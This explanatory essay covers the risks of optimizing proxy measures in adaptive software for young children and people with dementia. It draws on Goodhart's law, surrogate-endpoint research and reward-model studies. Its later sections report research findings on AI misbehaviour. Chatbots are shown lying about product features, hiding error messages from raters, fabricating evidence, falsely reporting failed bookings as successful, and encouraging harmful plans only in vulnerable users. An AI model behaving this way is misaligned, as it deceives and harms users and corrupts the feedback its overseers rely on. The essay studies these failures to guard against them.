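# What adaptive AI can safely optimize for young children and other users who cannot evaluate it

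## What is optimized when a system adapts, and who cannot evaluate the result?

Adaptive systems are programs that change what they present to a user according to data about that user. For example, a reading program might move a child on to harder words after a run of correct answers, and a video service might choose the next clip based on what a viewer finished yesterday. Developers set these systems to increase a measured quantity, such as minutes of use, correct answers, star ratings or a test score. Most adults notice when a program wastes their time or upsets them, and they protect themselves by complaining or no longer using it. Young children, people with dementia and people with intellectual disabilities also use adaptive software, but this protection can be weak or absent for them, so the choice of quantity matters far more.

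Two invented products, both close to real ones, illustrate the problem. The first is a picture-word app for four-year-olds. It shows some pictures and speaks a word, and the child taps the match. The app chooses which word comes next, how hard to make the choice and whether to play a little celebration. It is meant to help the child understand and use more words weeks later, away from the screen. The second is a music tablet in the living room of a woman with moderate dementia who lives with her husband. It chooses which song to play, when and how loudly, and is meant to make her days calmer and more enjoyable.

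### The adaptation loop

Both products would run the same loop. The system observes the user, chooses an action, records a score for what followed, and changes the rule by which it will choose next time. Glanz, Karpas and colleagues (2023), in *Robofriend*, describe a case small enough to see whole: a metre-tall teddy bear, with a screen in its belly, that reads stories to small groups of young children. While a story segment plays, a camera in the bear's nose finds the children's faces and estimates where each child is looking, and a microphone measures the noise. At the end of the segment the bear does one of five things. It praises the children, scolds them mildly, asks a question about the story, moves its head and arms, or simply goes on. The readings from the next segment then supply a score:

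score = a₁ × gaze − a₂ × fidgeting − a₃ × noise + a₄ × change in noise + a term for obeying hand-written rules

The designers choose the weights a₁ to a₄. A learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high totals more likely the next time the children are in a similar state, and the loop starts again.

The policy is the rule that picks the action, and the objective is the quantity that the policy's makers want it to raise, here the total score over a story. Glanz and colleagues say that their readings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for the children's attention, which they cannot measure directly. Attention is in turn a stand-in for the true outcome. The project grew out of research on how interactive storytelling supports language and thinking in young children, and the camera in the bear's nose can't measure that benefit. Part of the gap between the score and the benefit comes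 from how the score is calculated. The gaze term is an average over the faces that the camera detects, and the number of faces doesn't enter the score, so the score can rise when a bored child wanders off and drops out of the average.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) is about language models, but its notation fits any loop of this kind. Let R be the true value of what the system does in a given situation, and R̂ the value that the proxy assigns to it. A policy π has a true average J(π) = E[R] and a measured average Ĵ(π) = E[R̂], where E is the average over the situations that come up and the policy's responses to them. The loop changes the policy only to raise Ĵ. The bad case is an update that raises Ĵ and lowers J, and anyone who looks only at the scores will mistake it for progress.

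How far the two diverge depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for whatever raises its objective. Two systems can share an evaluator and still differ in how aggressively they search against it, as *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes training as search pressure that pushes a policy toward behavior a simplified score fails to capture. It therefore matters how much room a given kind of system has to search.

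### How widely a system can search

A fixed rule such as "after three correct taps, go up a level; after two mistakes, go down" adapts to each child, but its author specified every adjustment in advance. If the rule is poor, it gets neither better nor worse with use.

A bandit algorithm tries several options and gives more and more users the one that scores best. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes one used by the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit that offers free science courses to school pupils. When a student gets a question wrong, the system shows one of usually three to seven aids, all written by human experts. The algorithm finds the aid that works best on average for each question. A variant, the contextual bandit, also takes the student into account. An earlier system, described in *Multi-Armed Bandits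 for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013), chose exercises for seven- and eight-year-olds according to their estimated learning progress, again from a set that an instructional expert had drawn up. At worst, such a system gives everybody the worst option in the set. The objective still matters when experts have written a small set of options, because Schmucker and colleagues found that the aid that most helped students on their second attempt was not always the best one for later questions.

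Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. In full reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit, an action can affect which situation comes next, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The search therefore runs over sequences of actions. The bear has only five actions, but a story with ten pauses allows 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million, which is too many for a teacher to review. A picture-word app trained this way could learn to hold back a favourite animal until the child is about to quit because doing so brings more reward. Glanz and colleagues wrote rules against some sequences, such as two questions in a row, because they did not want the bear to experiment freely on children.

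Language models trained on human ratings have the widest choice of actions, because they can compose any text instead of selecting from a fixed menu. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that this training combines people's various reasons for preferring an answer into a single score, which may reward a reply that is reassuring but false. A talking version of the picture-word app could learn to plead with the child to stay, even though nobody scripted it to do so.

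Giving a system more room to adapt does not always make it more dangerous. Wahi proves only that if one set of policies contains another, the proxy's worst overestimate in the larger set is at least as bad as in the smaller. This result concerns the worst available policy, not the one a particular search will find. Distance from the starting point doesn't determine the danger either. Wahi constructs a case with three possible outputs, all worthless, where the proxy wrongly gives full marks to one of them. A set of policies that reaches far from the start, but away from that output, overestimates by at most 0.33, while a set that barely moves, but towards it, reaches 0.40. The music tablet could have the same problem even if it uses the simplest bandit. If one song on its list makes the woman go silent and rigid, and the score counts stillness as calm, the bandit will need very little searching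 to find that song.

### Judging, leaving and reporting

Three abilities ordinarily protect users: they can judge whether a system helps, refuse it or leave, and report harm afterwards so that somebody fixes it. These abilities are worth distinguishing because any one can fail while the others remain. A person can leave without understanding what went wrong, and someone who could not leave at the time may still be able to report it later.

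Four-year-olds are poor judges of their own learning. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (Meyer, Proft and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which preschoolers said they had understood instructions that made no sense and claimed to have always known words they had only just learned. A picture-word app that asks its users how they are getting on may therefore get unreliable answers. But in the paper's own experiments, three-year-olds often reported correctly that they did not know something. They looked through a window at a hidden toy animal while a partner, who needed to name the animal to win a sticker, asked for their help. When the window was blurry and the partner asked directly, the children said they did not know in 81% of trials, compared with under 2% when they could see clearly. When the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked instead,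 the figure was 45%. Control studies gave mixed evidence on whether the partner's need for help caused the difference, but children of the same age looked much more or much less able depending on how the task was run.

A four-year-old can also leave an app by putting the tablet down, but designers can make that harder. Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, coded 133 apps that children aged three to five used heavily. In 61 of them, obstacles in the interface prolonged play: levels that advanced by themselves, or an exit that the child could reach only through the settings menu. Of the 160 children, 145 had at least one such app among their favourites. People designed those obstacles, and the study did not look for learning algorithms, but the findings mean that minutes of use in a children's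 app may partly measure how hard the app is to leave.

Young children can probably tell a patient adult about an event but not rate a state on a scale. *Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children* (Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 81 studies and concluded that children under five cannot validly report on their own health. Children under eight recall things dependably for about 48 hours at most, and in one study three-year-olds said yes to questions when they knew the answer was no. Research on interviews with possible victims of abuse is more encouraging. *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations* notes that preschoolers' accounts tend to be short and weak on time and sequence, but are often about as accurate as older children's. *And Then He Hit Me* found that even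 three- and four-year-olds could give relevant information, in interviews that ran to hundreds of conversational turns. Weeks of dull tapping in place of play are much more like a state than an event, so a young child may be unable to report them.

Moderate dementia produces a different pattern. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* reports estimates that between 20% and 80% of people with Alzheimer's dementia are to some degree unaware of their own impairments, a wide range because methods and patients differ. Unawareness generally deepens as the disease advances, and it can affect some domains more than others, so the woman with the music tablet may misjudge her memory but judge her mood correctly. She may also find it harder to leave than the child does. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026)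 describes a recommender built for a platform whose clinical users are mostly older adults, many with dementia, and warns that such listeners may be unable to skip a song or easily communicate distress.

In *RadioMe*, Street, Fernie and colleagues (2025) tested a system that interrupts the radio with calming music when a wristwatch detects a stressed heart rate. Ten people with dementia, all with the capacity to consent to research, tried it at home. They reported that the music came on at random times and became repetitive, and that the system was too complex. People with more advanced dementia might not have been able to report these faults, and the data might have shown only how many hours of music were played.

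According to research cited in *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias*, people in later Alzheimer's disease may not recall what caused a feeling, but their reports of the feeling itself remain valid and reliable. Someone who can't answer "Did the tablet upset you this morning?" can still give a good answer to "How are you feeling?"

Adults with intellectual disabilities vary so much that generalizing is risky. According to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, many find questions about time, frequency and abstract matters difficult, and some tend to agree with whatever the interviewer proposes, especially when the question is hard. This affects both how they judge a system and how they report harm, since designers usually learn about both by asking questions. *Questioning the answer* raises the serious objection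 that much of this agreement may come from how professionals ask, rather than from a trait of the person. Support helps. In a Swiss study, *Adults with intellectual disabilities' satisfaction regarding their hospitalization*, participants rated a hospital stay some time after it ended, with an investigator present and with breaks. A person with an intellectual disability may switch off an app as readily as anyone else. If she keeps using it, though, she may be going along with staff suggestions out of habit, and the usage log would look the same as if she were enthusiastic.

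People's abilities also change. Marked swings in alertness are a core feature of dementia with Lewy bodies, a common form of dementia, and tiredness, infection or a change of medication can alter what almost anyone can do on a given day. A setting fixed at registration ("user can skip songs: yes") will be wrong some of the time.

### The candidate objectives

Designers of the two products could aim at any of six quantities, or at a mixture.

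| Candidate objective | Picture-word app | Music tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Time of use | Minutes and sessions played | Minutes of music, share of each song played |
| Approval | Taps on a smiling face | Taps on "like", or a yes when someone asks |
| In-program success | Correct taps | A falling heart rate after a song starts |
| Outside test | Knowledge of the words weeks later, with new pictures and a different adult | An independent assessor's rating of agitation |
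| Carer report | A parent's list of new words heard at home | The husband's rating of her mood that evening |
| Signs of distress (to reduce) | Crying, pushing the tablet away | Grimacing, pacing, pulling off the headphones |

Practice covers these rows unevenly. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Beyond the Engagement Trap*, an essay from a research group on children's media, asserts that adaptive systems optimize in real time for time spent, but it doesn't count products. *Word learning from a tablet app* notes that developers release most children's learning apps without any formal evaluation, so for many apps the outside test doesn't exist. Music studies in dementia tend to use clinical scales. *Music Attuned Technology* (Baker, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 pairs of carers and people with dementia using standard scales of symptoms and agitation. The trial planned in *Individualised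 Music Playlist Based on the Iso‐Principle for De‐Escalating Agitation* also measures carers' distress, which is useful to know but isn't an outcome for the person with dementia.

The goals in different rows can also conflict. *ELLA* (2026), on a storytelling robot for early language at home, describes a tension between repetition, which helps children learn words, and novelty, which keeps them interested. An app that maximises minutes of use would balance the two differently from one that maximises words learned.

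Chan and colleagues' music platform logs how much of each song a listener hears, their likes and dislikes, and how pleasant and energised they report feeling before and after a session. They trained a policy to raise predicted mood alone, using a model of listeners because they considered live experiments unethical. In simulation, compared with a policy that imitated the existing system, predicted pleasantness rose by 4.0% and energy by 3.7%, while predicted liking fell by 4.2% and the share of each song played by 5.2%. Chan and colleagues caution that the gains may partly reflect exploitation of the simulator, since they used the same model to train and evaluate the policy. The mood data are also incomplete, as only 5,319 of the 8,784 logged sessions have a report from afterwards. If the listeners who skip that report are often the tired or upset ones, the average will overstate how listeners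 felt.

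## Why can a good measure become a bad target?

A child who knows more words usually taps the right picture more often, so correct taps are a fair measure of vocabulary as long as nobody tries to raise them. Once an app chooses its actions to get more correct taps, the link between taps and vocabulary can weaken or reverse. The economist Charles Goodhart described the same problem in monetary policy in 1975, in an essay reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

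Neither wording explains why this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. All four could affect the picture-word app.

*Regressional Goodhart* requires only an imperfect measure. If the developers keep the activity that produced the most correct taps, it will probably be a good activity that also got lucky, for example because it went to a rested group of children.

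*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization pushes a measure to values where nobody has observed how it relates to the goal. Suppose an app scores children by correct taps per minute. At ordinary speeds, a faster child probably knows the words better, but at very high speeds the child is tapping at random. With two pictures to choose from, sixty random taps a minute still produce about thirty correct ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as a system scales up.

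*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the optimizer's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. If the app makes the right picture glow, correct taps go up and the child no longer needs to know the word. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades. The problem is less obvious when two things rise together because of a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which long answers from a language model tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good. Training for length would then produce longer answers that are no better.

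*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another party with its own goals. Suppose the app's owner buys activities from outside studios and pays them per correct tap. A studio can earn more by showing a dog beside a blank square and asking the child to tap the dog. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

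### When the best score is partly luck

How much harm these mechanisms do varies enormously, as two small calculations show. In the first, the app has 100 activities. Each has a true teaching value V, which nobody can see, and a measured score M:

M = V + E

E is the error in the score. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0, so an activity with V = 0 is average. V has variance 1 and E has variance 3. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

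The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning activity scores about 5.0. Only a quarter of the variance in M comes from V, so the winner's expected V is a quarter of its score, or about 1.25. The remaining 3.75 is luck. If the developers could see V and choose the activity with the highest V, its V would be about 2.5.

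The children get only half of the available benefit, and the score overstates their gain fourfold. But they do gain, and the chosen activity has only about an 8% chance of being worse than an average one. Searching through more activities still helps a little. The highest-scoring of 10,000 activities would score about 7.7 and have an expected V of about 1.9.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat, because Bayesian statistics corrects for it. Here, the correction is to divide every score by four. This removes the bias from the forecast but doesn't change which activity ranks first when all the scores are equally noisy. Scores for activities that only a few children have tried need a larger reduction, which can change which activity ranks first.

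Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the general case. For a goal with variance a, an error with variance b and a covariance c between them, the expected goal at very high scores is roughly this share of the score:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With the numbers above, the share is 1/4. They call the pattern benign. Among the very highest scores, the correlation between score and goal fades to nothing, but the expected goal keeps rising. Their proof assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which is untrue of the 100 activities, but ordinary regression gives the same share for independent normal errors without that assumption. The top of the fraction, a + c, is the covariance between the goal and the measure. So if everything is normally distributed, a measure that starts out positively correlated with the goal can't become harmful on average,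 however hard the system searches.

That reassurance depends heavily on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak law, under which too much optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. A software bug can easily produce a heavy tail. If one activity in a thousand counts every touch as a correct tap, it will outscore all the activities that count correctly, and a wide enough search will find it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which very large errors also tend to come with low values of the goal, so pushing the score up drives the expected value of the goal to its minimum.

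### When more becomes too much

The second calculation has no error at all. Let s be the amount of stimulation in the app, such as the brightness, noise and pace of its celebrations. Attention rises with stimulation, so M = s, and the system measures it perfectly. The benefit to the child is

V = s − s²/2

The first term accounts for how little a bored child learns, and the second for the harm from overload. The formula is invented, and only experiments on children's attention can show whether any real product behaves this way.

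| Stimulation s | Attention M | Benefit V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 |

Developers who collected data only from gentle apps, with s below 1, would find that attention and benefit rise together, and could reasonably conclude that attention is a good proxy for benefit. A system that then maximizes attention goes past s = 1 without any warning in its data, because attention keeps rising. At s = 2 the child would do as well without the app, and at s = 3 the app harms the child.

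This is a form of extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant attribute to an oversimplified model. A straight line fits well at low values, where the squared term is small, and badly at high ones. The discount that corrected the lucky winner doesn't work here, because no single factor turns an attention score of 1 into a benefit of 0.5 and a score of 3 into a loss of 1.5. Measuring attention more accurately wouldn't help either. Somebody has to measure the benefit itself at high levels of stimulation, or keep the system away from those levels.

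### What an incomplete objective sacrifices

Optimizing an objective may also harm something the objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited. In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommender cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the recommender optimizes, the total value rises at first and later falls.

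The same arithmetic can describe a child's day, with invented starting values. The four attributes are now picture-naming practice, stories in the app, free play, and talk with the family, and none can go below zero. The app's objective counts only the practice and the stories.

| Stage | Practice | Stories | Play | Talk | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
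| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the app helps, because this child had hardly any practice or stories. After the midpoint, each further gain takes away play and talk that are worth more than the gain. The child ends up worse off than before the app arrived, even though the objective rises the whole time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers a much wider class of cases. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, so no gain in one attribute can make up for endless losses in another. Diminishing returns are a common reason for this. It also assumes that at least one attribute left out of the machine's objective can fall very low, and that the machine keeps pursuing the same incomplete objective to its limit. Under these assumptions, the person eventually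 ends up worse off than at the start, whatever optimization method the machine uses. The loss has no fixed limit if the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens. A bandit algorithm that chooses among five hints for a vocabulary question may never have enough influence over a child's day for this to happen, but a system that can alter its pace, rewards, notifications and stories might.

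The same work also gives conditions under which small improvements remain safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as how much the person gains when one more unit of the limited resource goes to it. The objective must include the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity and value them as the person does. The machine must also be efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so yields more of what it is optimizing. If both conditions hold, a small enough step that raises the machine's objective also benefits the person.

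In the child's day, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value. At the start it is 0.5 for practice and stories and about 0.07 for play and talk, so a little more app use is safe. At the midpoint all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the guarantee ends. Somebody must notice this and then change the objective or switch the system off. In the model, a human who sees the full state of the world at regular intervals does this, and the machine has to move slowly enough for the human to keep up. Without the assumption of efficiency, the machine might sacrifice an afternoon of play for one extra tap, and the choice with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately. Penalties and caps on optimization are other ways to keep a system within a safe range.

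### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as blood glucose or tumour size, that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients, because the surrogate is quicker or cheaper to observe. The statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for such measures in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate should capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome, so that once researchers know how the surrogate has changed in a patient, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome.

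Under this criterion, correct taps in the picture-word app are a valid surrogate only if children who made the same number of them know equally many words weeks later, whichever version of the app they used. Correct taps fail this test when one version has the glowing picture, because children who made twenty correct taps with its help will know fewer words than children who made twenty without it.

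Few measures meet Prentice's criteria for surrogate endpoints, a standard that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls very high and probably unrealistic. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* adds that a marker can satisfy the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another. This matters for adaptive systems because an app that retrains every night gives children a slightly different intervention each day.

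It may seem enough that a treatment improves the surrogate and that a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that it isn't. Both can be true while the treatment makes the outcome worse, which they named the surrogate paradox. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three situations that can produce it:

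- The treatment also affects the outcome directly, in the opposite direction. A celebration might encourage more correct taps, for example, while its noise drowns out the next word.
- Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Children whose parents talk to them a lot may tap more accurately and also learn more words at home, so taps would predict vocabulary even if the app taught nothing.
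- The treatment improves the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others. An update might raise the scores of confident children, who already know the words, while struggling children get lost and learn less than before.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known example. Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are at greater risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so it was natural to hope that they would also save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients with few or no symptoms. They then randomized only the 1,727 patients whose premature beats a drug had suppressed, giving each an active drug or a placebo.

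The investigators stopped the use of encainide and flecainide early. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributed 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group to arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators did not know the mechanism behind the excess deaths.

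Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonlethal events were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning of the extra deaths. A doctor treating one patient would have seen a better heart recording and no new complaints. If the patient then died, the doctor could easily have blamed the earlier heart attack. Only a comparison of deaths in the treatment and placebo groups revealed the harm.

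The trial doesn't prove that suppressing irregular heartbeats is always dangerous. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the trial's result too broadly, to heart conditions it never studied. Similarly, a proxy measure that worked for one product and one group of children may not work for a different product or group.

### When a proxy can be trusted

Proxies can work, and nobody could develop a medicine or a reading program without them. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes one success and one failure. American regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. Regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain, but later results showed no effect on how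 patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. In terms of the app, they compare children who use a new version with children who use the old one:

1. Within each version, children with higher scores tend to have better true outcomes, all the way up the scale.
2. The new version shifts the whole distribution of scores upward, so that for any score one cares to name, at least as many children exceed it as before.
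3. Among children with the same score, those using the new version do at least as well on the true outcome as those using the old one.

Each of the earlier failures violates one of these conditions. The stimulation example violates condition 1 because higher attention no longer accompanies higher benefit above s = 1. An update that helps confident children but sets back struggling ones violates condition 2, even though the average score rises. The glowing picture violates condition 3. An average score can't reveal any of these failures. Developers need the true outcome as well as the score to check conditions 1 and 3, and the weakest children's scores as well as the average to check condition 2.

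The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that breaks one of them may still be safe. A more serious limitation, which Hsiao and colleagues point out, is that researchers can check the conditions only in a study that measures both the proxy and the true outcome, but they usually want to rely on the proxy in a later study that measures only the proxy. By then, the relation between the proxy and the outcome may have changed. Hsiao and colleagues therefore estimate how much it would have to change before an apparent improvement could conceal harm. If a small change would be enough, the proxy is a poor basis for a decision.

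An adaptive system makes this problem worse because it searches for new ways to raise the proxy. The developers may have validated correct taps as a proxy on last year's version, but the policy may have since started using hints and rhythms that nobody tested. The proxy stays safe only if its relation to the true outcome holds for everything the system can try, or if somebody keeps measuring the true outcome and steps in when the two diverge.

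### Users who cannot object

Most adults do part of that job without any formal study, because they experience what the designers left out of the objective, such as lost sleep, irritation and wasted evenings. A user who complains about an app or deletes it plays roughly the same role as the human who can switch off the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

In the stimulation example, suppose that adults stop using the app as soon as it does them more harm than good, which happens just above s = 2. Their attention then drops to zero, so a system that maximizes attention will settle at about s = 2, where users get no benefit but come to no harm. If they have an alternative that gives them a benefit of 0.375 on the same scale, they will leave above s = 1.5, and the system will have to stop there. The system still maximizes only attention, but attention is now a better proxy for benefit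 because users leave harmful designs, so those designs no longer score well.

The four-year-old and the woman with the music tablet may not provide this correction, so their attention can keep rising to s = 3 and beyond. Other people's complaints may not protect them, because a system that adapts to each user could learn to keep s lower for adults, who would otherwise leave, and raise it for users who never leave.

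## What happens when a system learns from the approval of users who can be misled?

Training a system on user ratings goes wrong when the system can get users to approve of something that harms them. Ratings can still reveal dissatisfaction that continued use hides, because a user who never leaves an app can press a thumbs-down button. Chatbot companies already train their systems on such ratings, and the picture-word app could do the same with taps on a smiling face.

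### How a rating becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the hearts that users can put on its replies. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of replies, but training requires a score for every reply the chatbot tries out. The researchers therefore collected a million past exchanges, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely.

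Two more reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Han and colleagues compared three weights for hearts: 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In a live test, the version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. It also said goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was still typing. This is causal Goodhart with real users, because training increased goodbyes, which tend to come at the end of good conversations but don't make them good.

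Anyone who reads a few transcripts will notice surplus goodbyes. Mistaken approval is harder to see. Let U be what a reply is really worth to the user, and b what the user believes after reading it. The user can't observe U yet, so the rating follows an expectation:

rating ≈ E[U | b]

A system can raise this number and earn the same reward either by giving better help, which raises U, or by making the user too optimistic, which changes only b.

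Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured customers' satisfaction separately from how much they benefited. Their chatbot advised customers simulated by a language model, who had to choose among three products. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Anyone else scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction, but their average score fell below zero, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three had it. When customers instead rated the chatbot after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction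 and benefit rose together. In an online study, real participants also got better results and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on these later ratings.

### Raters who miss errors

Research on paid raters had already pointed to this problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a system did. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees a log of the work. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the rater has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer a log with no message to one with an error, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

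Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the system by more than before, which raises its apparent performance. They define a second fault, overjustification, in which the system corrects a rater's underestimate in a way that leaves the user worse off. A picture-word app would be overjustifying if it spent half of each session on a parade of stars to show how much the child had learned. Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Under that assumption, a policy that is the best possible according to the ratings but not in reality must show at least one of the two faults when compared with a truly best policy that the ratings rank lower.

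Raters can also see everything and still lack the time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program. Raters were paid more for correct judgments. They judged outputs from each model before and after it was trained on a reward that imitated human judgments. After training, their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, although the outputs were barely more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on one version of the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming.

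The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and it wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests raters tended to write. A model trained on correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, so most of the effect came from the reward rather than from training in general.

### How a model learned whom to manipulate

A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal much about themselves as they talk. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model does with that information. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Another copy of it played most of the users and decided how they would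 rate each reply, while GPT-4o-mini played the users in one task where Llama was not realistic enough. A third model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only examples labelled good or bad, which is the form in which companies receive thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, the researchers gathered the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings, and training shifted the chatbot towards the former. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds:

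- *Therapy talk.* Users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting somebody, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them. It learned to encourage them, even offering advice on how to go about it.
- *Booking.* The user wanted a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.
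- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.
- *Politics.* The chatbot learned to agree strongly with a user's views, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user could be won over in these ways, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore split those users into two groups. "Gameable" users had a background that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising nearly everyone else properly. The result held when other details in the background, rather than explicit statements of gullibility, distinguished the groups.

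### Why the average hides the harm

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a system gets higher ratings by manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose manipulation raises each vulnerable user's rating by 1 point and lowers everyone else's by 0.5, and 2% of users are vulnerable.

| Who is manipulated | Calculation | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 | −0.47 |
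| Only the vulnerable | 0.02 × 1 | +0.02 |

Training on ratings rewards a system for manipulating only the vulnerable users, although it discourages manipulating everyone. The system can misidentify some users and still be rewarded. If it manipulates all the vulnerable users and, by mistake, a share f of the others, the average rating changes by 0.02 − 0.49f, which is positive as long as f is below about 4%.

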